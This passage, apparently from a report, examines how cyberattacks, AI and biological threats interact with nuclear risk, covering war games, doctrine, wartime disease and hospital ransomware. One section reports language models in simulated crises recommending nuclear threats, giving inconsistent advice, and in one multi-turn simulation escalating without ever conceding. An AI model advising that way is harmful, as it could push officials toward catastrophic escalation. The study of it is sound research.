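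This reasoning doesn't apply if the leader expects enough weapons to survive. A country with submarines at sea and several ways to communicate with them loses little by waiting for engineers to investigate, so the pressure is probably weakest in the United States. Acton thinks fears of being disarmed are already acute in China, Russia and Pakistan, and most likely in North Korea. Russian experts disagree about how much cyber weapons add to this danger. Three, including a former general in the missile forces, wrote that Russia's nuclear command systems are isolated and probably not vulnerable. Another called cyber weapons "probably the most dangerous development" among the new non-nuclear threats.

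Fear of cyberattack could also lead a government, years before any crisis, to give more officers the authority to launch or to remove electronic locks that it thought hackers could jam. Both steps favour "always" in Feaver's always/never dilemma and make unauthorized use more likely. Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, interviewed officers during the Cold War and found that they tended to treat a loss of communications as a sign of attack. Complete communications blackouts are far less likely now, and the United States no longer delegates launch authority in advance.

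### Spying mistaken for preparation to attack

Nuclear-armed rivals have a defensive reason to spy on each other's forces, since they want to know if the other side is preparing to launch. They watch from satellites, listen to radio signals, and may also try to get inside each other's networks. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that rivals want this network access for intelligence in peacetime and for attacking the enemy's nuclear forces in wartime. The victim of an intrusion may not be able to tell quickly which purpose it serves.

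Suppose a government finds foreign software in its nuclear command network during a crisis. Its experts may need more time to work out what the software can do than its leader has to decide how to respond. Even if they soon establish that it only copies information, that information might reveal where mobile missiles are. The discovery also proves that some defences have failed, whereas a government that hides a missile from satellites seldom learns whether the camouflage worked. The leader might conclude that an attack is close and put forces on alert, and the spies would then see the signs of preparation for an attack that they had been looking for.

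The leader could also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq when it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Richard Clarke, then a White House official, recalled that the government assumed Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from the United States, Canada and Israel. Acton warns that a third country's spying could similarly push two others towards war, although a leader who knows how uncertain the attribution is might respond less forcefully.

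Time is the main protection against both mistakes. In peacetime, experts can study the software for weeks and diplomats can complain about it. In June 2019 the United States revealed that it had placed malicious software in Russia's electricity grid as a deterrent, and Russia did not respond with force. Finding such software in nuclear systems would be more alarming, especially during a war. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examined how Chinese and American leaders think about such intrusions and how their forces carry them out. It concluded that the risk of unintended escalation in a future crisis between the two countries "cannot be dismissed".

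### Entanglement

Entanglement means that nuclear and non-nuclear forces share equipment or networks, so an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. The same satellite may warn of nuclear missiles and help intercept conventional ones. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, argued that non-nuclear weapons increasingly threaten such systems. In a war between the United States and either China or Russia, both sides would have strong military reasons to attack these shared systems, and could badly damage each other's nuclear command systems while trying only to win the conventional war.

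A cyberattack could lead to nuclear war even if the attacker has no nuclear aims, because the victim may see its warning or communications systems fail and have to guess why. If the United States thought Russia was interfering with its early-warning system, for instance, it might infer that Russia wanted to weaken American missile defences before a nuclear strike. The United States could make this mistake even if it did not fear being disarmed. It might respond with nuclear threats or, in the worst case, nuclear weapons.

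Malicious software may also spread beyond its target. A military planner can estimate how likely a bomb is to miss and hit the building next door, but predicting where software will spread is much harder because it requires a complete picture of how the enemy's networks connect. Completely separating nuclear networks from other networks would help, but this is hard to do, partly because every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom has missiles or aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons.

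Recent wars have included physical attacks on entangled forces. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian radar that watches for nuclear missiles. In June 2025, in Operation Spider Web, they hit bombers that Russia used to attack Ukraine but that can also carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that leaders can tell an attack on a shared system from the start of a nuclear war, though the distinction was fairly easy to make here because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2026) concluded that further entanglement appears inevitable.

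Some analysts think entanglement makes war less likely. A report from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggests that leaders may decide that attacking dual-use weapons is too risky, and calls this "deterrence through entanglement". It recommends that the United States keep building such weapons. The same report says the United States can plan to attack its enemies' dual-use weapons without undue fear of escalation. These claims are hard to reconcile, because deterrence through entanglement depends on leaders fearing escalation.

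Schneider's position is in between: she thinks the danger depends on how a network is built. A few satellites that do both jobs are tempting targets, and their loss would be alarming. If hundreds of sensors share the work, an attacker gains little from disabling one and the victim hardly notices. But a large network is also more complicated, which makes accidents harder to foresee and false information harder to trace.

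### What did 115 teams do in a war game?

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested some of these ideas in a war game with 580 players, run at universities, military colleges and research centres, mostly in the United States. More than half the players had at least fifteen years of professional experience, though only about one in six claimed expertise in nuclear matters.

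Teams of four to six played the cabinet of an invented nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. The researchers randomly divided the teams into four groups. One group had a secret cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Another learned that the neighbour had the same weapon to use against them. A third group faced both conditions, and the fourth faced neither.

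| Who had the cyber weapon | Teams that put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Teams that used nuclear weapons in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Only the team | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides | 38% | 11% |
| Only the neighbour | 28% | None |
| Neither side | 28% | None |

None of the teams that faced the neighbour's cyber weapon without having one of their own used nuclear weapons. If fear of losing control makes leaders strike first, these teams should have been the most likely to use them. In the first scenario, 60 percent of the players in this group said their weakness made them more restrained with nuclear weapons, and in the second 48 percent did. Some explained that they held back because they doubted whether their weapons would work.

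Players seemed far too confident in their own cyber weapon. The researchers had described it in almost the same uncertain terms as the neighbour's, but more than four-fifths of the teams that had it in the second scenario used it. About 30 percent of the teams without one still included one in their plans. Of the 43 teams that planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 wanted to use a cyber weapon, often together with air strikes or other physical attacks. Having the cyber weapon seems to have made players bolder, even though they often described it as the less escalatory choice.

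The weakness still led several teams to try to protect their ability to retaliate by automating a launch or by letting lower-ranking officers order one. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if a cyberattack on the command system succeeded, and planned to tell the neighbour about this order. No team used nuclear weapons out of fear, but these arrangements could turn a computer failure into a nuclear war.

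Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, and the written plans show how the players reasoned. But only 9 percent of the second-scenario games, at most ten teams, included nuclear use, so the difference between 21 and 11 percent could easily be due to chance. The players faced no opponent who reacted to their moves, and no lives depended on their choices. To study the worst case, the researchers also made the cyber weapon much more powerful than a real one is likely to be.

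In the game, players read about their weakness in a briefing and had time to discuss it. No team had to decide within minutes whether a blank screen meant an attack. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that doubt about one's own weapons leads straight to a first strike, but they provide little evidence about false warnings or entanglement.

### Do cyberattacks usually make conflicts worse?

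Governments have attacked each other's networks for decades, and studies of real disputes find little sign that cyberattacks make them more violent. Erica Lonergan, who studies cyber conflict, writes in an Atlantic Council article that most experts used to assume cyber operations would dangerously escalate conflicts, and have only recently begun to change their minds.

One explanation is that people care about how an attacker does harm, as well as how much. In a 2019 paper, Kreps and Schneider described "firebreaks" between cyber, conventional and nuclear force, which are thresholds that people treat as important even when the damage on either side is the same. According to *Responding to Uncertainty*, their survey found that the public is less willing to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. If leaders feel the same way, even a destructive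 cyberattack is unlikely to provoke nuclear retaliation. The firebreak offers less protection if a leader launches to prevent a feared nuclear attack rather than to punish a cyberattack.

Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen argue that cyber operations can help leaders avoid escalation by letting them respond to a provocation without killing anyone. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, the United States answered with a limited cyber operation instead of air strikes. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019) describes a survey Valeriano and Jensen used to test the idea. They asked about a thousand adults in each of three countries, the United States, Russia and Israel, to advise one of two fictional nuclear-armed rivals in a crisis. They varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether the possible responses included cyber operations.

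Only 10 percent of the Americans, 16 percent of the Russians and 5.5 percent of the Israelis wanted to escalate. Across the three countries, 243 people chose a show of military force when they had no cyber options, compared with 158 when they did. This fits the idea that cyber operations can replace riskier moves, though people with more options may pick any one of them less often.

Other results from the survey are weaker. Jensen and Valeriano report that cyber options made Russians more likely to choose de-escalation, but the difference, 53 versus 49 percent, could be chance. Among Russians who had cyber options and chose to escalate, the most popular cyber response was an attack on the rival's nuclear command and control. Only 24 people chose it, but Acton worries most about this type of cyberattack.

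A later essay, the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, warns policymakers not to count on cyber operations to calm a crisis, because nobody has experience of their use in a military crisis between two equally matched nuclear powers. The record of past cyber operations ending peacefully may also be misleading, since governments often choose them when they already want to avoid a fight. The peaceful outcomes may then owe more to the governments' caution than to the choice of weapon.

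Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that the effect of cyber operations depends on the situation. In relatively peaceful times, such as most of the period since the Cold War, cyber operations ease tension because they give leaders nonlethal options. In a serious crisis, the same operations could start a war or make one worse. If they are right, decades of fairly harmless hacking during ordinary rivalry are poor evidence of what hacking would do in a confrontation where both sides already fear a nuclear attack.

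### What might AI change?

AI could make false warnings less likely. Software can compare far more sensor readings than a person can, and could quickly flag a sensor that disagrees with the rest. Schneider notes that AI could also help a warning centre keep track of events when some sensors have failed. Faster analysis would also improve safety if it gave a leader ten minutes to decide instead of five.

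But AI could also remove some of the clues that people have used to recognize false alarms. In 1980 officers grew suspicious because the numbers made no sense and different screens showed conflicting information. A program that combined every report into one confident estimate might hide such conflicts. Schneider warns that people find it harder to judge what to trust when complex software processes everything in one place. Developers would also have no records of real nuclear attacks to train the program on, so they would have to rely on simulations and could not be sure how it would perform in a real crisis. Leaders might also come to expect faster decisions, which would use up the time that faster analysis had saved.

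Experiments have only begun to test these possibilities. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, ran crisis games for players with at least ten years' experience in national security. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, what players knew about a rival's use of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. This suggests that leaders may not panic just because an enemy has adopted AI. But the games were about a rival's AI, and an error in a country's own warning software might be more dangerous. The AI of early 2023 was also far less capable than today's.

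The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) argues for more war games about AI that advises decision-makers, because the real systems are secret or do not exist yet. War games can change policy. *Proud Prophet*, a 1983 American war game, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that shocked its participants and helped turn American policy away from the belief that anyone could control nuclear escalation.

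### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also put AI models into simulated crises. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models from American and Chinese developers on 151 invented scenarios, about half of which involved a crisis or war. In the crisis and war scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose between five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which real countries were involved, and in some versions they added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike. They asked every question five times.

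Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers to the crisis questions, and recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. The advice also depended on the country. Averaged over all the models, 31 percent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the state was North Korea, compared with 10 percent when it was the United States. This difference is not necessarily bias, since some countries' real strategies rely more on early nuclear threats.

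The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to a crisis question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For about a quarter of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others.

A simulation by Kenneth Payne, which Jensen and colleagues summarise, had more alarming results. Models led opposing states through a crisis over several turns, and the norm against nuclear use did not hold them back. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side yield. Under pressure, the models reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew. The results may differ from the benchmark's partly because Payne's models faced an opponent over several turns, whereas those in the benchmark answered single multiple-choice questions.

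Neither study is good evidence about how governments would behave. A language model writing about a crisis has nothing at stake, whereas leaders know that they could lose their country and their own families. Leaders also have advisers who argue with them and officers who may question an order. Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts, so nobody knows whether people would have made fewer nuclear threats. The models they tested are no longer the newest, and a military system with its own instructions and data might respond differently.

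The studies are more useful as evidence about AI models that government staff might consult. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but an AI model could still influence the assessments and options that reach a leader. An analyst who asked a model for advice only once would not see that it might answer differently the next time.

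## How do biological dangers interact with nuclear and cyber ones?

A biological attack might provoke a nuclear response, and a natural outbreak might look like an attack. War spreads disease, and hackers can shut down hospitals when people most need them. Some of these links are documented. Others are inferred, because each step has happened somewhere but nobody has observed the whole sequence. The rest are speculative, since they concern situations with no close precedent.

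### Which states threaten a nuclear reply?

Several nuclear-armed states have said they might answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and some of their statements are broad enough to cover a cyberattack.

| State and year | What it says about non-nuclear attacks |
|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | Might use nuclear weapons after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" |
| United States, 2022 | Needs nuclear weapons to deter a "narrow range" of other strategic-level attacks |
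| Russia, 2024 | Might use them if anyone uses weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies or its forces abroad |
| India, 2003 | Keeps the option after a major biological or chemical attack |
| United Kingdom, 2021 | Might reconsider its promise to spare non-nuclear states if biological, chemical or comparable threats required it |
| China, since 1964 | Promises never to use nuclear weapons first |

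The American wording has caused the most argument. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), a periodic statement of nuclear policy, defined the attacks mainly by their targets, such as civilians, infrastructure and nuclear command and control. The key paragraph names neither biological nor cyber weapons. According to Defense News' *Yes, a cyberattack could spur the president to launch a nuclear attack* (2018), a leaked draft had referred to attacks in space and cyberspace, and many specialists took it to allow a nuclear reply to a major cyberattack.

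*US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018) reports that Patrick Shanahan, then deputy defence secretary, said the new wording would "lower the risk of nuclear use by anyone". A colleague at the same briefing declined to say when the United States would respond to a non-nuclear attack, such as a massive cyberattack, with nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative published a critique warning that officials would gradually add less serious attacks to a category defined only by examples.

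The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) sounds more restrictive but does not say which attacks fall within its "narrow range". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Aims to Improve Missile Defense, Modernize Nuclear Weapons* took it to include biological and even cyber weapons. Joe Biden had campaigned for a policy of using nuclear weapons only to deter or answer nuclear attack. The review rejected this as too risky because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage and some allies were especially vulnerable to them. Both reviews promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that honour the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2018 the United States reserved the right to change that promise as non-nuclear weapons developed, but the 2022 review drops this reservation.

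The Pentagon is again revising its nuclear guidance. Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes a greater emphasis on limited strikes and on tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use within a regional war. Two senators urged the defence secretary to drop the plans (Wilkins, *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). Officials have argued for the change mainly by citing regional wars, but a president with more small nuclear options might also find it easier to consider using one after a biological attack.

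The Indian Prime Minister's Office (2003) announced that India would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack, but contradicted this in the same statement by keeping the option of using them after a major biological or chemical attack. The 1999 draft doctrine did not include this exception (Carnegie Endowment, 2016). The Arms Control Association's *India's Nuclear Anxieties* attributes it to a wish to deter more kinds of attack. In 2019 India's defence minister said that the future of the no-first-use pledge would depend on circumstances. The 2003 statement does not mention cyberattacks.

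Russia's 2024 doctrine allows a nuclear response to "other types of weapons of mass destruction", a term that normally includes biological weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. Russia said much the same in 2020, but the protection of its forces abroad is new, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The doctrine also keeps an older condition that allows nuclear use in response to damage to important facilities that would disrupt Russia's nuclear retaliation. In Jamestown's summary, this condition does not specify a type of weapon, so it might cover a cyberattack.

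### Do these threats deter attacks, or trap the leaders who make them?

The United States has given up its own biological and chemical weapons, so it cannot reply to such attacks in kind. Supporters of nuclear threats argue that nothing else would deter an enemy. Their usual example is the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq had both kinds of weapon but did not use them against the American-led coalition. President George H. W. Bush had warned Saddam Hussein of "a terrible price", and the head of Iraqi military intelligence later said that Iraq had expected a nuclear reply if it used them.

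In *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, Scott Sagan (2000) thinks this evidence is inconclusive. He writes that Bush had privately ruled out a nuclear reply. The United States had also threatened to remove the Iraqi government, which may have worried Saddam more. Iraqi officials had reasons to say the nuclear threat had deterred them, since this explanation made Iraq look like a victim and was less embarrassing than admitting that its leaders feared for themselves. Bush's letter had also warned against terrorism and destroying Kuwait's oil installations, but Iraq ordered terrorist attacks and set fire to the oil fields anyway.

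Sagan nevertheless believes that nuclear threats can deter biological attacks, but he objects to them because of how they do so. In standard deterrence theory, an attacker holds back if the harm from retaliation, multiplied by its probability, exceeds the expected gain from attacking. A threat raises that probability because a president who threatens and then does nothing loses credibility at home and abroad. It has this effect even though it does not change a country's weapons or interests and everyone knows that leaders bluff. If the attack comes anyway, the president may feel compelled to use nuclear weapons when he or she would otherwise have chosen not to, a problem Sagan calls the "commitment trap".

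A threat of nuclear retaliation can prevent biological attacks and still make nuclear use more likely. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that in a crisis without such a threat, the chance of a biological attack is 10 percent and the chance of a nuclear reply to it is 5 percent. The overall chance of nuclear use is then 0.5 percent. If a threat cuts the chance of attack to 4 percent but raises the chance of a nuclear reply to 50 percent, the overall chance of nuclear use rises to 2 percent, four times as high. Whether the threat is still worth making depends partly on how many people the biological attack would kill. Someone who expects millions of deaths might accept the added nuclear risk.

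Sagan's main evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. After they turned up in October, he told advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." Kennedy felt bound by the warning, although it had been vague. But leaders can also back away from such warnings. President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line in 2012, and did not attack when the Syrian government crossed it a year later. Neither threat was explicitly nuclear, and Sagan acknowledges that there is no direct test because nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. The deterrent effect is therefore inferred, and the possibility that a warning would trap a president into using nuclear weapons is speculative.

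Sagan also warned that nuclear threats could make other states more likely to use biological or chemical weapons by accident, without authorization or after a false alarm. He proposed firmly promising devastating conventional retaliation instead. More than twenty years later, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, Sagan (2023) still argued for ending "calculated ambiguity", the practice of deliberately leaving it unclear whether a state would respond with nuclear weapons.

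### Was the outbreak an attack?

After an outbreak, it may be unclear whether there is anyone to retaliate against. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon deliberately infected people with salmonella, and 751 fell ill. Health investigators thought food handlers were the probable source, and learned the truth only a year later, when the commune's leader accused some of his own followers. The anthrax letters of 2001 were obviously an attack, but it was unclear who had sent them. Some officials and journalists first suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq, and the FBI took almost seven years to settle on Bruce Ivins, an army microbiologist.

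The origin of Covid-19 is still unresolved. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization said that most of the available evidence suggested the virus came from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared information the group had requested. American intelligence agencies also disagree about which of the two happened, and most hold their view with low confidence. In 2021 they agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon.

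The uncertainty still soured relations between China and the United States, both nuclear powers. In March 2020 a spokesman for China's foreign ministry suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. Two months later President Trump called the pandemic a worse attack than Pearl Harbor. Neither government treated it as an act of war, which shows that an unexplained pandemic can kill millions without leading to war, even between governments that suspect each other.

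Suspicion is more dangerous during a war. In March 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of running military biological laboratories there. The United States had funded Ukrainian laboratories, but under a programme to secure dangerous pathogens left from Soviet times and to detect outbreaks. The UN's disarmament chief said the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia took its complaint to the other members of the Biological Weapons Convention, who reached no consensus. It then asked the Security Council to investigate. In the November 2022 vote, only China joined Russia in favour, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained.

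American officials feared that Russia was preparing an excuse to use biological weapons itself. In its 2022 review, the U.S. Department of Defense complained of Russia's "false narratives" about weapons of mass destruction. Russia is not known to have used biological weapons in Ukraine. But its 2024 doctrine makes a biological attack on Russian troops abroad a possible reason for nuclear use, and Russian leaders would decide for themselves whether one had happened. The idea that they would ever justify nuclear use this way is speculative. False claims about biological weapons have contributed to a war before. In February 2003 the American secretary of state told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making them. The United States invaded the next month, and inspectors never found any such laboratories. Historians disagree about how much such claims caused the invasion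 and how much they only helped to justify it.

Better evidence would make false accusations easier to refute, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that the convention's members took no meaningful steps to strengthen it in 2025, and that the United States stopped some of its disease monitoring at home and abroad. If doctors detect an outbreak late, they will have fewer early samples to help trace its origin. Poor attribution also weakens deterrence. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) lists the loss of confident attribution as one of four ways AI could make deterrence fail.

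### What does war do to disease?

War has caused epidemics throughout recorded history. People who flee their homes crowd into camps and shelters, where infections pass easily and clean water is scarce. Hunger weakens the body's defences, so children die of diseases they would survive if they were well fed. When hospitals close, the sick go untreated, routine vaccination stops, and nobody may notice an outbreak until it is large.

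In July 1994 more than half a million people fled from Rwanda into eastern Zaire within a few days. Almost 50,000 of them died in the first month, mostly from cholera and other diarrhoeal diseases. In Yemen, where war has wrecked water systems and clinics, doctors recorded about 2.5 million suspected cases of cholera between 2016 and 2021. Gaza had its first case of polio in 25 years in August 2024, after ten months of war had disrupted vaccination. Typhus, which lice spread among crowded and hungry people, killed perhaps three million in Russia during and after its civil war. Troop movements helped spread the influenza of 1918, though nobody knows how many of its victims would have lived in peacetime.

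The link between war and disease is well documented, but its size is often disputed. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated that war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo caused 5.4 million deaths between 1998 and 2007, mostly from disease and malnutrition. Critics replied that the committee had assumed too low a peacetime death rate, and so counted many deaths that would have happened without the war.

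Radiation from a nuclear war would leave survivors less able to fight infection, because it damages the bone marrow that makes white blood cells. An attack on cities would also destroy much of the medical care survivors needed, because hospitals and their staff are mostly in cities. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed or injured about 270 of the city's 300 doctors. Abrams and Von Kaenel argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1981 that burns, radiation, crowded shelters and the collapse of sanitation would together expose survivors to severe epidemics.

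Recent research has concentrated on climate and food instead. The famine estimates by Xia and colleagues count people without enough to eat but do not model infections. The National Academies end their 2025 study with a long table of research they want governments to support, from weapon effects and fires to crops and community resilience. The table mentions health once, in a row about inequality, and does not mention infectious disease. Leaving out infections makes the studies easier to interpret, since each covers fewer uncertain steps, but they probably understate the deaths as a result.

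A nuclear war would almost certainly cause epidemics, because much smaller wars do. The same inference doesn't extend to a worldwide pandemic, which depends on travellers to carry the disease between continents, because air travel might largely stop after a major nuclear war. Survivors would be more likely to face many local outbreaks of diarrhoea, measles and pneumonia than one new disease that spreads worldwide.

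### What happens when hospitals lose their computers?

On 12 May 2017, WannaCry began to spread around the world. It was ransomware, malicious software that makes data unusable so that attackers can demand payment to restore it. Britain and the United States later blamed North Korea. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services in England. It also reported an estimate that the trusts cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. Emergency departments in five areas had to send some patients elsewhere.

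Ghafur and colleagues (2019) compared hospital records from the week of the attack with those from the weeks around it. They found that total admissions fell by 6 percent and planned admissions by 9 percent at infected hospitals. They estimated that the lost work cost £5.9 million and found no increase in deaths, though they noted that deaths are a crude measure of harm to patients. A researcher found a way to stop the malware within hours, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of a longer failure.

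Studies of longer attacks have found more harm. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay examined ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021, using records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. They looked at patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, because attacks change who arrives afterwards. About three in 100 such patients normally die in hospital, and during an attack about four did. They estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients in those years. The total number of deaths must be higher, because this estimate leaves out patients with other insurance or none.

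Patients at neighbouring hospitals may suffer too. In May 2021 ransomware disrupted a group of hospitals in San Diego for about a month. Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two nearby emergency departments that were not attacked. Ambulance arrivals there rose by 35 percent compared with the month before, the typical wait grew from 21 to 31 minutes, and more than twice as many patients left without seeing a doctor. The study covers one city and can't prove that the attack caused every change, but the timing fits, and a simple explanation is that patients went to these hospitals instead of the disrupted ones.

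In 2024 a cyberattack disabled a company that tested blood for several London hospitals, and King's College Hospital later confirmed that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

Cyberattacks have also disrupted health care during a pandemic. In March 2020, an attack forced a Czech hospital that tested people for Covid-19 to shut down its computers and postpone operations. Ransomware crippled Ireland's national health service in May 2021, in the middle of its vaccination campaign, although vaccinations continued. Nobody has measured how many extra infections or deaths these attacks caused, so the claim that a cyberattack could make a pandemic much worse remains an inference.

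Cyberbiosecurity is the protection of biological data and facilities, including laboratories, drug makers and hospitals, from digital interference. Researchers began to treat it as a distinct field in the late 2010s. They worry about theft, and about tampering that could delay the response to an outbreak or make people distrust scientific results. Some public evidence supports the concern about theft, since Britain, the United States and Canada accused Russian intelligence in 2020 of trying to steal research on Covid-19 vaccines. The danger that digital interference could cause an outbreak remains speculative, because there is no publicly known case of it.

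### Has anyone seen these links cause a catastrophe?

War has spread diseases that killed millions of people, but most of the other links have never contributed to anything close to a global catastrophe. Even a thousand times the ransomware deaths estimated in the Medicare study would be at most 67,000, far below Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold of ten million.

But harm doesn't always grow in proportion to the size of an attack. Patients in San Diego could go to another hospital, which would have been impossible if every hospital in the country had failed at once. On the other hand, staff might cope better than expected, as Irish vaccinators did. The small cases show that cyberattacks can harm patients, but not how much worse a nationwide attack during a severe pandemic would be.

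Experience is an even weaker guide to nuclear retaliation. No nuclear-armed state is known to have suffered a biological attack that killed thousands of its people, so no leader has had to decide whether to carry out a threat to retaliate for one with nuclear weapons.

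## Should the three be treated as one problem?

Among people who want to treat the three threats as one problem, some want researchers to study them together, some want to rank them on one scale, and a few want a single office to be responsible for all of them. Someone can favour joint research and still think that nuclear weapons and pathogens need separate treaties.

In *Confronting Future Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, Baum (2015) observed that researchers increasingly studied catastrophic threats as one field. Their early work had studied one hazard at a time, according to *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), and critics later called that approach too simple.

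### Do the threats have common causes?

If one condition produces several threats, dealing with each threat separately leaves that condition in place to produce more. Cremades (2026), who studies complex systems at the University of Leeds, therefore wants governments to address the shared causes. On this view, more capable states, sturdier food systems and better oversight of AI would each protect people against many dangers.

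Rivalry between states is the most obvious shared driver. In the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), respondents ranked economic confrontation between countries first among immediate risks and armed conflict between states second. The Forum considers the two closely linked, so that when one worsens, it affects the other. But the survey measures people's worries, which are weak evidence about causes.

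If rivalry between states drove all three threats, better relations should reduce them all. The early 1970s give mixed evidence. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature the same year. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Rivalry also explains little about criminals who hack hospitals for money, although it may explain why some governments shelter them.

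Weak institutions are a less convincing common cause. A government that has run out of money or public trust will struggle to contain an epidemic or restore a power grid, so weakness clearly makes the harm worse. It is less clear that weakness makes attacks more likely, since some of the states with the most nuclear weapons also have some of the most capable institutions.

AI is the most concrete reason to treat the biological and cyber threats as one problem. The same model may be able to help with both hacking and laboratory biology, so a company that releases it without good safeguards could increase both dangers at once. AI's effect on the risk of nuclear war, however, depends mostly on how armed forces use it in their own systems.

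### Cascades through food, power and trade

Threats with different causes may do damage by disrupting the same systems. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) sorts catastrophes by the critical system that fails, the way the failure spreads around the world, and the reasons people fail to prevent or limit it. A critical system is one whose disruption beyond some limit would make it much harder for humanity to survive in its current form. Examples range from the human body to the food supply. If a large asteroid hit the Earth, the food system would fail for lack of sunlight, the dust blocking the light would have spread worldwide, and prevention would have failed because nobody could deflect the asteroid.

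This way of sorting puts nuclear war beside asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions, which could also cause famine by darkening the sky. Avin and colleagues point out that a planner who considers them together might take more interest in producing food without sunlight. If a food programme cost $10 billion and prevented expected losses of $6 billion from nuclear war and $5 billion from eruptions, it would be worth funding only if the planner counted both benefits.

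On this scheme, however, nuclear war has more in common with a volcano than with a cyberattack. A pathogen and a computer worm (a program that copies itself) both spread through human-built networks, such as airlines and the internet, whereas soot from a nuclear war would drift through the air. The scheme therefore gives a better reason to compare pathogens with computer worms than to group either with nuclear weapons. Avin and colleagues describe how a cyberattack might spread but don't include one among their eight example scenarios.

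Damage from the three threats could still spread to the same systems later, because farmers need fuel and fertiliser, and ports need electricity, working computers and healthy staff. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews what might kill everyone and argues that extinction would be hard to bring about, since most disasters would leave survivors somewhere. The greater worry is that power and food supplies would fail one after another and leave the survivors less able to withstand the next disaster. Florian Jehn summarises this argument in *What could go wrong?*, a guide to expert lists of catastrophes.

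*Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a 2023 report for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, identifies ten hazards that could grow into a global catastrophe. Stauffer and colleagues selected them after reviewing the literature, surveying experts about 302 hazards and consulting specialists. Jehn's summary of the ten includes nuclear weapons, deadly pandemics, armed conflict, the disruption of infrastructure and hazards from internet-connected devices. The report treats climate change and AI as drivers that cut across the list.

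Stauffer and colleagues also looked for features that make such hazards dangerous, including exponential growth, worldwide reach, harm that spreads between systems, and the ability to overwhelm established responses. A contagious disease can have all of these, and a nuclear war can have all but the first. These features are therefore useful warning signs, but they don't show that the ten hazards work the same way.

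### Gaps between agencies, and limited money

Governments mostly assign these threats to separate agencies. Defence ministries deal with nuclear weapons, health ministries with epidemics, and other agencies with computer security. Orback (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026*, argues that governments can't deal with man-made risks in "isolated silos". The Global Challenges Foundation's *Conclusion* gives an environmental example, in which separate agencies manage forests, oceans and emissions even though changes in one affect the others.

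A similar gap could arise if an AI model could help someone make a pathogen. Health officials would understand the disease but might have no authority over the software company, and a technology regulator with that authority might employ no virologists.

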